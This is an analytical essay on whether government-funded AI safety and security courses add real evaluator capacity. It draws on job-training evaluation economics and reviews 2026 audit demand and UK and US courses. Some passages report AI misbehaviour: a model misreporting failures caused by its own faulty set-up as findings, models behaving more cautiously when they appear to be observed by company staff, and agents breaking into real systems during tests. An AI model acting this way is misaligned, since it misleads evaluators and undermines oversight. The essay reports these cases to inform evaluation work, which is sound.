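# Publicly funded training in AI safety and security: does it build real capacity?

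## How to tell whether a training programme worked

Governments fund training courses in AI safety and security so that more people can test, protect and oversee advanced AI systems. Many are short courses lasting from a few hours to about sixteen weeks. The demand for skilled people comes from laws and from commitments that AI companies have made. The people needed include AI evaluators, who design, run and interpret tests of what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Evaluators who are independent of the company whose system they examine are called third-party auditors. Also needed are AI security engineers, who protect AI systems, their data and their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from attack or misuse.

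Public money pays for teaching, but a course can run smoothly without adding anyone who does oversight work well. Few AI courses have outcome data that would settle whether they add such people. Economists have argued since the 1970s over a very similar problem in job training for unemployed and low-paid people. Their methods can be applied to AI courses almost unchanged, and evaluators can repeat their mistakes.

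### What a placement rate leaves out

In a hypothetical course, 100 people start and 70 finish, a completion rate of 70%. Six months later, 56 of the 70 have jobs, so the provider can truthfully advertise a placement rate of 80% of completers, although the rate is only 56% of starters. Twelve of the 30 dropouts also have jobs, so 68 of the 100 starters are in work.

None of these numbers measures the effect of the course, which depends on what would have happened to the same hundred people without it (the counterfactual). If 58 of them would have had jobs by then anyway, because they were already applying or employers were hiring, the course added 10 jobs. The other 58 jobs are deadweight, meaning outcomes that the public paid for but would have had for free.

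Comparing completers with dropouts is not a reliable way to measure a course's effect. People who finish courses tend to be better organised, healthier or less short of money than people who drop out, and all of that helps in finding work. Such pre-existing differences between people who enter or finish a course and those who do not are called selection. In the invented cohort, 80% of completers have jobs against 40% of dropouts, but because of selection this does not show that finishing the course doubled a person's chances.

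A course with a higher placement rate does not necessarily have a larger effect than one with a lower rate. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) tests whether early outcomes predict effects, using data from an experiment on the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), the main US federal training programme of the 1980s and 1990s. It compares trainees' employment and pay when they left the programme and 13 weeks later, the figures managers used to judge training centres, with the experiment's estimates of the programme's effects on 43 subgroups of trainees over 18 and 30 months. The early figures did not predict the later effects, and in some cases higher early figures went with smaller effects. Heckman and his colleagues call their results suggestive because the 16 centres in the experiment were volunteers, but I know of no good reason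 to expect early figures to predict effects better for a newer kind of course.

 

Trainees' own verdicts are no better a guide. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, used the same experiment and found no relation between what participants thought the programme had done for them and its measured effect. Participants gave higher ratings when they had received more service and when they were better off than before, which suggests that people judge a course by these signs rather than by the difference it made.

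### Offers, places and no-shows

The cleanest way to see a counterfactual is to let chance create it. Suppose that the invented course has 250 qualified applicants and that a lottery offers places to 125 of them. The other 125 form the control group. Because chance made the split, the two groups should be alike in motivation, talent and luck as well as in age and schooling, and any later gap larger than chance would produce is the work of the offer. Not everyone with an offer turns up:

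| Invented lottery | People | Started the course | In a job six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a place | 125 | 100 | 85 (68%) |
| Control group | 125 | 0 | 75 (60%) |

The effect of being offered a place is the plain difference between the groups, 8 percentage points. It covers everyone with an offer, including the 25 who never came. The effect of taking a place is that figure divided by the difference in take-up:

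effect of taking a place = effect of the offer ÷ (take-up among those offered − take-up in the control group)

Here that is 8 ÷ (0.80 − 0), or 10 percentage points, which matches the 10 extra jobs among 100 starters. *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs* (Bloom, 1984) set out this adjustment, and evaluators of US training programmes still use it. If 20 people in the control group had found an equivalent course elsewhere, the control group's take-up would be 16%, and the same 8-point gap would imply an effect of 8 ÷ (0.80 − 0.16), or 12.5 points, for the people who trained because of the offer.

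Dividing the effect of an offer by the share of people who take it up gives the effect of taking part, provided the offer does nothing for people who ignore it. *The Green Jobs and Health Care Impact Evaluation* (Peck, Litwok and Keele, 2016) describes this assumption as often valid. The adjustment matters more when more people ignore the offer. Take-up ran from 76% to 93% at the four US training programmes in that study. In the JTPA experiment, Heckman and colleagues report that 41% of the men and 37% of the women with access to the programme never took part, so the effect of taking part for men was about 1.7 times the effect of the offer. A government deciding whether to fund a course should mostly care about the effect of the offer, because some of the people it makes offers to won't attend, while someone deciding whether to attend should care about the effect of taking part.

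Lotteries need a lot of people to give precise estimates. In the invented example, the 8-point gap has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 6 points, so a useless course would produce a gap of 8 points or more, in either direction, about one time in five. Earnings are even noisier. When Peck and colleagues simulated an experiment with 500 people and a realistic spread of pay, the standard error of the offer's effect was about $845 a year, more than the $600 they took as a typical small effect of training. Using data on only 189 people at a Michigan college, they estimated that those who took a place gained $6,290 over 18 months, but whether this was statistically significant depended on which standard formula they used for the error. A single AI course with a few dozen students is therefore unlikely to demonstrate a moderate effect on pay, even if the lottery is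 well run.

### The dip before enrolment

Most courses don't allocate places by lottery, and the simplest substitute is to compare trainees' pay before and after. This tends to overstate the benefit of training, because people often sign up when something has just gone badly, such as a layoff or a cut in hours, and programme staff have often been told to look for such people. Their pay therefore falls shortly before they enrol. Ashenfelter and Card (1984), in *Using the Longitudinal Structure of Earnings*, found that men who entered US federal training in 1976 had earned $200 less in 1975 than in 1970, after inflation, while the pay of similarly aged men had risen by about $1,700.

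Much of the fall in earnings before enrolment is temporary. *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs* (Smith, 1996) tracked the JTPA control group, whose members had applied for training but not received it from the programme. Their average pay returned to its old level within six months. Any programme that enrols people at the bottom of the dip and surveys them a year later will therefore report a large rise in earnings, even if it taught them nothing.

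A common fix is to subtract a comparison group's rise in pay over the same years from the trainees' rise, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes general wage growth but not the rebound, since the comparison group had no dip to recover from. The estimate then depends heavily on the choice of base year. For men who finished training in 1976, Ashenfelter and Card tried a version that compares pay in years equally far before and after the decision to enrol. The estimated effects were gains of $9 and $439 a year when they assumed that pay in 1976 had determined enrolment, but losses of $736 and $873 when they assumed it was pay in 1975. The data did not clearly favour either assumption.

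Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, argued that the usual focus on pay contributed to bias in evaluations of training. Recent moves into and out of work predicted enrolment better than pay did, and training was often a form of job search. Matching people on those moves removed much of the bias.

### LaLonde's test

In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), the economist Robert LaLonde measured how far wrong a careful analyst can go without random assignment. He used the National Supported Work Demonstration, a US programme of the mid-1970s that guaranteed 9 to 18 months of paid, supervised work to women on welfare and to former addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. Because participants were chosen at random, he knew roughly what the true effect was, an increase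 in yearly earnings of $886 for men and $851 for women, in 1982 dollars.

The men's figures also show how much a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the programme's effect. Their pay had nearly halved before entry, from $2,860 two years earlier to $1,472 in the year before. Between 1975 and 1978, the trained men's earnings rose by $2,910, but the control group's rose by $2,063 without the programme, so about 70% of the apparent gain was deadweight.

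LaLonde then estimated the programme's effect as an economist without a control group would have. He drew comparison groups from two national surveys, narrowed them to people who looked more like the trainees, and applied the then-standard statistical methods. After he adjusted for every recorded characteristic, the estimates for men ranged from a loss of $1,228 to a gain of $1,466, depending on the comparison group. Checks on the data did not reliably catch the bad estimates. One comparison group of women closely resembled the trainees in background and earlier pay, but its estimate was still about $2,100 too high.

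The first major reply came from the economists Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba in 1999. They took the subset of men with two years of earlier pay data and estimated a propensity score for each person in the data, which is the probability of being a trainee given their recorded characteristics. By comparing trainees only with people who had similar scores, they came close to the experiment's result. Many researchers found this encouraging for matching.

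Imbens and Xu (2024) reanalysed the same data with ten modern methods in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* and reached a more guarded conclusion. Matching requires a comparison group that includes people who resemble the trainees, and records that capture every difference affecting both enrolment and later pay. The first requirement can be checked, and usually met by dropping people who have no counterpart. Once Imbens and Xu had done this, the methods largely agreed with one another, and their estimates were also close to the experiment's when the comparison group came from one survey. With the other survey, the estimates were negative, whereas the experiment showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

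The second condition cannot be tested directly, but a placebo test gives a strong hint. Imbens and Xu used each method to estimate the programme's effect on pay in 1975, before training began, when the true effect had to be zero. Every estimate was large and negative. The trainees therefore differed from the comparison groups in some way the records did not capture, and the earlier match with the experiment looks at least partly like luck. The methods passed the same test on data about Massachusetts lottery players, which included six years of earnings before the win.

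Smith (2000) thought that researchers had spent too much effort choosing between methods and too little on the quality of their data, and he traced the habit back to LaLonde, whose trainees and comparison groups came from different labour markets. This criticism seems right, if incomplete. A matched comparison deserves a fair amount of trust if it uses several years of earnings records, compares people from the same local labour market and passes a placebo test, but very little if it matches on age and schooling alone.

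Experiments have limits too. The JTPA experiment covered 16 of more than 600 training centres, and it found that young men with access to training earned less over the following 18 months than those in the control group. According to Heckman and Smith's *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates*, Congress responded with large cuts to the youth programme, whose budget had been $540 million in 1994.

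### Jobs that someone else would have had

Even if training places are assigned by a perfect lottery, the results can mislead about the programme's effect on the total number of jobs. If a trainee gets a post that another qualified person would otherwise have filled, the trainee gains but the country does not. An ordinary experiment cannot detect this displacement. If the person who loses out is in the control group, the loss widens the gap between the two groups and makes the programme look more successful than it was.

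Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, designed a trial in France to detect displacement, where people who get help take jobs that others would have got. The programme gave young, educated job seekers intensive job counselling, which teaches less than a course does, but displacement can occur with either. The researchers randomly set the share of job seekers who would be offered counselling in each of 235 local labour markets (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all), then randomly chose who would get the offers. The markets with no offers showed how job seekers fared when none of them had the advantage of counselling.

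After eight months, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a lasting job than neighbours without an offer. J-PAL, a research network to which the trial's authors belong, reports that those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have a lasting job than similar people in towns without the programme, so nearly all of the apparent gain was jobs that the neighbours would otherwise have had. The neighbours' loss reached 7.7 points where competition for jobs was fiercest, and by twelve months the advantage of having an offer had disappeared in all areas. Only 35% of those with an offer enrolled, and the rest seem to have been hurt by the competition too. This breaks the assumption behind dividing the gain by take-up, which is that the programme doesn't affect people who don't enrol.

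How much training adds to AI oversight therefore depends a lot on whether posts are unfilled. If an institute cannot find anyone competent to test a model, training one competent applicant adds an evaluator, but if it already has forty good applicants for two posts, training another mostly changes who gets hired, though it may raise the standard slightly.

### Pay and oversight capacity

Nearly all the evidence described so far concerns jobs and pay, partly because governments already hold those records. The earnings effect, the difference in pay that a programme caused, is a reasonable measure if the aim is to help people who earn too little, but a poor measure of whether a country has become better at checking AI systems.

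A course's effect on earnings can differ from its effect on AI oversight. A person can take a public course in AI security, use the certificate to get a better-paid job in ordinary software, and never examine an AI model. The course has then raised earnings without adding to oversight. An engineer who takes the course might leave a technology company for a government testing team and accept a pay cut, so the earnings effect is negative even though oversight gains a skilled evaluator. If a regulator's existing staff take the course and stay in the same jobs at the same salaries, a study of their pay would find no effect, even if they can now spot a badly designed test.

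Capacity also depends on how well people do the work, which a job title does not show. Of two third-party auditors, one may miss most of what matters. Measuring capacity therefore requires tracking the share of people who reach each stage, from enrolment to still doing competent evaluation work, and the last stage requires a direct test of skill. An evaluator of such a course could give the people offered a place and the control group the same AI system, with known faults planted in it, and count how many faults each group finds.

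## The evaluators and engineers that AI oversight needs

Training courses add most to oversight when they prepare people for jobs that government testing institutes, independent auditors, regulators and AI companies cannot otherwise fill. In 2026, laws and promises gave these employers much more work, but little was said about who would do it.

### Who needs them

On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company promised to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for safety controls are due a month later. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Four weeks is too short to train anyone, so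 the companies can only hire people who already do this work or similar work.

Under pressure after a run of incidents with rogue AI agents, OpenAI had already made a safety agreement with four firms in November and set out plans for external evaluators, according to Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Several US states have proposed compulsory audits of AI companies by independent verification organisations, private bodies that belong to neither the industry nor the government. Irwin (2026) covers most of these proposals in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, and Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) covers California's.

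| Place | Position in autumn 2026 | Role for outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Law passed in July | Check whether companies keep their own safety promises |
| California | Two laws signed in September | Standards for verification organisations and a registry of evaluators |
| Massachusetts | Bill before the legislature | Yearly compliance audits, plus evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months |
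| New York | Law signed | None, since legislators dropped the audit clause in an early draft |
| US Congress | FRONTIER Act introduced, unlikely to pass this Congress | Judge whether the largest companies' risk practices are good enough |

The laws create work for regulators' own staff too, who have to read these audits and judge their quality. Some governments also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a team that tests the most advanced models before release and works with the leading AI companies, the UK and US governments and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

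All this demand is small by the standards of most professions. If the Massachusetts schedule applied to the six companies in the White House agreement, with one model each, they would need six compliance audits and 18 risk evaluations a year. If an evaluation took eight people two months and an audit took eight people three months, the work would fill 36 full-time posts. With two models per company and teams twice the size, it would fill 120. The staffing figures are guesses, and the totals leave out government institutes and the companies' own teams, but they suggest a need for dozens or a few hundred very capable people. That is a different problem from the mass retraining that most public programmes attempt.

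### How an evaluation works

Evaluators begin by choosing a risk and narrowing it to claims that evidence could support or undermine. METR (2026), a US nonprofit that AI companies invite to test their models, did this when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It narrowed the model's possible effect on AI research to two claims: that using the model would now dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was meeting the thresholds in its own policies or whether the model had any particular alignment properties (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intended), so the evaluation is not a general safety certificate.

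Evaluators next build the test, which needs tasks that resemble the danger, a sealed place to run them and a rule for scoring the results. For Opus 5.5, METR used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments with ratings attached. The AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks for a model to attack. To have something to compare scores with, METR also has people attempt the tasks and grades difficulty by how long they take (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

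Then the evaluators run the test and try to get the model's full performance out of it, a process called elicitation. They give the model the tools, instructions, time and computing budget that a determined user would give it, read the records of what it did, and work out whether each failure came from the model or from the set-up. METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 for its capability testing, which left little time to start over if a test went wrong.

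Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from Epoch AI, a research group that gave AI models its own routine work. One model, GPT-6 Astra, was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their budget of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Readers who did not check the runs would have believed this conclusion.

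A model may also change its behaviour depending on who it thinks it is talking to. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce tested this by giving models the same tasks from different apparent users. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI company staff. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, which makes the effect harder to detect.

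Finally, evaluators must judge what the result shows, which is partly a matter of statistics. If a model fails a dangerous task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty. A hundred straight failures would lower that upper limit to about 3%. An evaluator who reports "the model cannot do this" after ten attempts has made a beginner's mistake, and a regulator who does not know to ask how many attempts there were will miss it.

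Most of the judging is harder to teach. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually deep access to the company, but much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured in advance the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings. Without that right, readers could not have known how much of the case was missing. Bargaining over access and wording is therefore part of an evaluator's job, and few technical courses are likely to cover it.

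Auditors also do more than test models. To check whether a company keeps its safety promises, as the Illinois law provides, they have to read policies and incident reports and question staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. Somebody from accountancy, law or safety inspection might do this part of the job well after a short course in how AI companies work. I expect that would be much easier than training the same person to design cyber tests.

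### What AI security engineers do

AI security engineers first identify what an attacker would want, such as the model's weights, the training data and the keys that let software use the model. For each, they work out who can reach it, limit access to the people who need it, and attack their own defences to find gaps. Once the system is in use, they watch for misuse and investigate break-ins.

Most of that is ordinary computer security, which an experienced security engineer already knows. But now the intruder may be the AI system being tested. Lost Coast Outpost reports that in 2026, AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. Building the sealed environment for a test has therefore become security work, and an evaluator who gets it wrong can cause the harm the test was meant to measure.

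Evaluators also have to protect their own systems. Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile blog post about METR, recounts two lapses that METR had disclosed. Somebody stole one of its access keys and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed, and a flaw in a public web page exposed unpublished evaluation data. If a leading evaluator can make such mistakes, smaller auditors with access to company secrets probably need security staff before they need more testers.

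### Experience and pay

The AI Security Institute's advert, which closed on 30 August 2026, was for a manager to run its cyber and autonomy team's research programmes, so it is only an indirect guide to what the institute wants from hands-on testers. Applicants had to have delivered technical programmes in similarly uncertain conditions. They did not have to be machine learning researchers, but had to understand advanced AI well enough to challenge researchers on the quality of an experiment. They did not need a degree, a certificate or a set number of years' experience. Instead, candidates faced a take-home exercise and four interviews. A course certificate might help a candidate reach the exercise, but would not replace it.

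Appointment also depended on security clearance, which normally requires five years' residence in the UK. Such rules can keep well-trained people out of government posts.

Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on level. The institute adds a technical allowance, worth roughly two-fifths to half of the total, to a base salary of about £40,000 to £75,000. The government is paying well above its own base rates to compete for these people.

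Ottenheimer quotes a METR advert for a specialist in cyberforensics, the investigation of computer break-ins, at $402,048 to $578,583 a year. The bottom of that range is around twice the top of the institute's. The jobs differ, and two adverts are too few to represent a whole labour market, but the gap suggests that some people whom governments train will move to evaluators that pay more, which would still be a gain for oversight.

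### A shortage of experience

Almost everyone in the field agrees that too few people are qualified to do this work. Irwin writes that not enough people have the skills to staff verification organisations for a regime as demanding as the one in the Massachusetts bill, and that training them may take longer than many realise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an impossible one. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the Illinois auditors as a profession that does not exist.

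These are opinions, and some come from people with a stake in the answer. Frazier's own courses teach some of the skills in question, and AVERI exists to promote auditing. Settling the matter would require a count of working evaluators, a list of posts that have stayed empty and the number of applicants for each post, but employers rarely publish any of this. The few public headcounts are tiny or vague. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, and Irwin says six METR staff are involved. More than 200 people signed a September letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators, but they included other AI researchers as well as evaluators.

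Sara Jacobs, a member of the US House of Representatives, told Irwin that a bill she is drafting with her colleague Don Beyer would have the government do some of the evaluating while independent organisations build up their staff.

The kind of training worth funding depends on whether the field is short of applicants or short of experienced applicants. If hardly anyone applies, introductory courses make sense because they bring in people who would not otherwise have considered the work. If hundreds apply but few have ever built a reliable test, training more beginners mostly adds to the number of inexperienced applicants. In that case supervised practice is scarce, and the people who could supervise it are the experienced evaluators everyone is trying to hire.

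The evidence fits a shortage of experience better, since the complaints in these accounts are about skill and none describes a lack of interest. METR's pay offer makes sense for an employer competing over a handful of specialists, although high pay also reflects what AI companies offer the same people. The institute's long series of interviews suggests that it has plenty of candidates to filter, although government employers tend to interview at length anyway. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs to match the developer's team role for role, because a team without a counterpart to a given specialist cannot check that specialist's work. If he is right, an audit team needs several people who could have held senior jobs at the company under audit, and a sixteen-week course cannot bring beginners to that level. I would change my mind if employers published figures showing that entry-level posts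 were attracting only a few credible applicants each.

Requiring independence shrinks the pool of evaluators further. Curi (2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics point out that a lead investigator of an incident at OpenAI is married to a man who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended, and that it takes no money from the leading AI companies. People in the industry told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that former company staff are well placed to judge what models can do.

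Contracts create a similar difficulty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two new laws, told CalMatters that evaluators worry about whether companies will let them back in. So the better qualified evaluators are, the less independent they often are. This is the strongest reason I can see for public money in this area. A government could pay security engineers, statisticians and inspectors from other industries to learn AI evaluation. They would arrive without friends or shares in the companies they examine, though somebody would still need to teach them the judgement.

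### What AI models now do for themselves

Beginners in technical fields usually learn by doing the simpler parts of the work under supervision. In evaluation, that means writing test code, running it, reading records and making charts. AI models now do much of this work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For public models, this now reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them. During a sixteen-week course that teaches people to code evaluations, the length of task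 that models can handle may therefore double.

Evaluators also use AI models to read evidence. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it had to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and some 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the small team used AI for much of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in credits. No group of junior analysts could have read all the material in time. The investigators warned in their report that their AI assistants were often unreliable, and they had no sure way of knowing whether one AI system was describing another accurately.

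The models do badly at design and judgement. METR asked models to invent new evaluations and had its own staff score the results. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. At Epoch AI, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the marking scheme and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

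Those weaknesses may not last. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because a model could now do it acceptably on the first try most of the time, and it has partly automated that step in its daily work. For now, though, models tend to do well at the work employers have traditionally given juniors and badly at the work they have kept for senior staff.

I think this is mostly bad news for beginners. An evaluation team that once needed two juniors to write and run its tests may now need none, and each experienced evaluator can supervise more testing with AI help. With less labour per test, teams should also run more tests, and a careful newcomer could check some of the results. But checking takes the skill that GPT-6 Astra lacked when it mistook its own faulty set-up for a discovery, and people have mostly learned that skill by making such mistakes themselves, in the junior jobs that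 are now at risk. Without those jobs, employers would have to find another way to produce experienced evaluators, and supervised practice on real evaluations seems the most likely substitute. A course that mostly teaches people to run standard tests would prepare them for the part of the work that models already do best.

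## AI security courses that governments pay for

Governments pay for many AI courses, including some on security, but hardly any try to teach people to evaluate AI systems. Most of the British courses are for people who use AI at work or managers who buy it. American funding goes mainly to cyber security students and one Army programme for technicians. The table lists the main courses, along with a privately funded one in Valencia, Spain, the only one listed that aims to train evaluators.

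| Course | Length | Who can take it | Assessment | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops on the standard EN 304 223 | 2 hours | Staff of UK organisations that build or adopt AI | None announced | UK government |
| Alan Turing Institute cyber-security course | 4 hours, online | Anyone, though it is aimed at small firms | Quizzes, completion certificate | UK government, through its BridgeAI programme |
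| AI Skills Boost | Short online courses | Anyone in the UK | Digital badge on completion | Technology firms supply the courses, government the website |
| TechUP's AI foundations course | 8 weeks, 2 live hours a week | UK-resident graduates of any subject | None announced | A UK research council |
| US Army AI Technicians | 32 weeks, full time | Selected Army employees | Graded projects, tests, a final team project | US Army |
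| Summer research at the University at Buffalo | One summer | 10 undergraduates a year | Research project | US National Science Foundation |
| Secure AI agents for manufacturing, Buffalo and Georgia | 8 modules | 54 students | None announced | US National Science Foundation |
| International Programme on AI Evaluation, Valencia | 150 hours over five months | 40 fellows | Research project, diploma | Coefficient Giving, a private funder |

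### Courses that last a few hours

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired the consultancy Frazer-Nash to run free workshops in March and April 2026 on EN 304 223, a standard that sets baseline cyber-security requirements for AI systems. The standard comes from the European standards body ETSI. According to Frazer-Nash's *Free training opportunity in cyber security of AI systems* (2026), the workshops were for people with little experience of AI security, with tailored sessions for small businesses and for legal, data, procurement and security staff. The firm's examples of the dangers include prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

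DSIT's *AI cyber security virtual training workshops* (2026) says the government aims to increase knowledge of the standard and support its adoption. DSIT doesn't claim that a two-hour workshop can train an evaluator, so the fair test is whether organisations that sent someone now meet more of the standard's requirements. DSIT could have tested this easily because places were limited. If more organisations applied than there was room for, it could have allocated places by lottery and asked both groups six months later what they had changed.

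Workshops like these may increase the demand for evaluators more than the supply. A procurement officer who has learned to ask suppliers for security test results creates work for people who can produce them.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, offers a similar course online. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Cyber Security in the Age of AI* describes four modules that take four hours in total, with no prerequisites and no technical content. They cover new threats, security controls, safe adoption of AI and what to do after a breach. Learners get templates for assessing weaknesses and a certificate for finishing all four modules. An employer could take the certificate as a sign of interest, but not much more. The course has worked for a small firm that had no plan for a breach and now has one.

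AI Skills Boost is much larger and mostly teaches people to use AI. It aims to train 10 million UK workers by 2030. By January 2026, according to DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), learners had completed 1,001,147 courses from eleven companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That total counts a person who finished five courses five times. It also includes the companies' own employees, many of whom would presumably have had the training anyway, and combines introductory lessons with advanced machine learning. DSIT will not publish a breakdown by course or company because the companies consider it commercially sensitive.

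An earlier government scheme gives reason to distrust such totals. Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'*, recalls the "skills toolkit", a website of free courses that the Department for Education set up during the pandemic. Its figures counted web hits as registrations and, for some courses, three minutes spent looking at a resource as a completion. The department stopped publishing the data after the statistics regulator raised concerns. Patel also found that about 60% of the courses listed on the new programme's website, the AI Skills Hub, charge a fee, although nearly all of those from the biggest technology companies are free.

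The Hub attracted just over 2,000 users in its first seven months, according to PwC UK, which designed it. The number grew quickly after ministers relaunched the programme in January 2026. Ministers reported 55,952 registered learners on 19 March (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and 65,965 on 24 April (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Hub's contract has received £4 million, or about £60 for each person registered by April, though some of that paid for research and work with businesses.

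DSIT estimates that the whole programme could add more than £7.5 billion a year to the economy. The estimate assumes that training raises output by 1% for 10 million workers, who each produce about £77,000 a year on average. The 1% is a guess, and DSIT calls the result highly uncertain. To judge value for money, the government plans to track use of the site, uptake of courses, productivity gains and survey evidence of better skills and job prospects. If the surveys ask learners for their own opinion, the answers will probably be as poor a guide as trainees' ratings were in the JTPA experiment. A comparison group would help more, and with this many learners it would be easy to form one by inviting people to join at random times.

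### Two courses that last weeks or months

TechUP, a British training organisation, ran an eight-week online course in January 2026 for graduates of any subject, with priority for people from under-served groups. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of research, paid for it. TechUPTraining's *Artificial Intelligence* lists two live hours a week, plus independent study and group mentoring. The syllabus ranges from the history of AI and the nature of intelligence to ethics and regulation. Two sessions on machine learning let students build simple models without writing code. The course also includes advice on applying for a PhD funded by the same council.

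TechUP's course introduces AI security to people who would not otherwise have considered the field. Its sixteen live hours will not prepare an arts graduate to test an AI model, and TechUP does not promise that they will. The course's success depends on how many students go on to further study they would not have started without it, but TechUP's account of it includes no figures on what students did next.

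The best-documented public course is the US Army's AI Technicians programme. Since 2020, the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center in Pittsburgh has worked with Carnegie Mellon University to train people to build and maintain the Army's AI systems. *AI Technicians* (Savelka, Kultur and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the university, describes the programme's first four years, in which it trained 59 people. All of them already worked for the Army, and their education ranged from high school to graduate degrees. They studied full time and in person, as a group.

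The training lasted 16 weeks at first, because the job was mainly to set up and maintain the computing that AI systems run on. As the center kept expanding its idea of the job, the course grew to 32 weeks, about twice the upper limit for a short course. Trainees now study cloud computing (renting and managing computers over the internet), Python programming, data engineering, and how to build AI components into software and evaluate the result.

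Trainees learn mostly through projects that imitate real work. They study a worked example of the skill they need, then complete partly written code. A program marks each attempt and gives advice, and they can try again as often as they like. Afterwards they write about how they solved the problem and comment on one another's accounts. In the second semester they also spend 16 weeks on a team project that introduces them to the center's own work. They work out what the users need, build and deploy a system, evaluate it, and deploy an improved version. University mentors and supervisors from the center meet them every week. This is close to the supervised practice that beginners in AI evaluation lack.

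The university collected unusually good data. Trainees took a test of knowledge and skills at the start and end of each semester and answered 28 survey questions on topics such as their confidence. Software logged every assignment they submitted. Center staff assessed the team projects, and the researchers held group discussions with trainees and their supervisors, including some after the trainees started their new jobs.

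In the first year, overall marks ranged from just above the pass mark of 70 to a perfect 100. The spread narrowed over the years, and the latest group had the highest median. In each of the last three years, trainees scored better at the end of a term than at the start.

The improvement from year to year is weak evidence that the teaching got better. The center chose its first trainees more or less at random, to represent its varied workforce, then began picking people with more technical aptitude. Scores on the test given at the start of term, before any teaching, also rose every year, as better selection would produce. Savelka and colleagues make the same point, and add that changes in the content make the years hard to compare.

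The knowledge gains within a term are more convincing. There was no comparison group, but few people learn to administer cloud services in four months without studying it, so most of the gain probably came from the course. A before-and-after comparison is much more reliable for a test of specialised knowledge than for pay.

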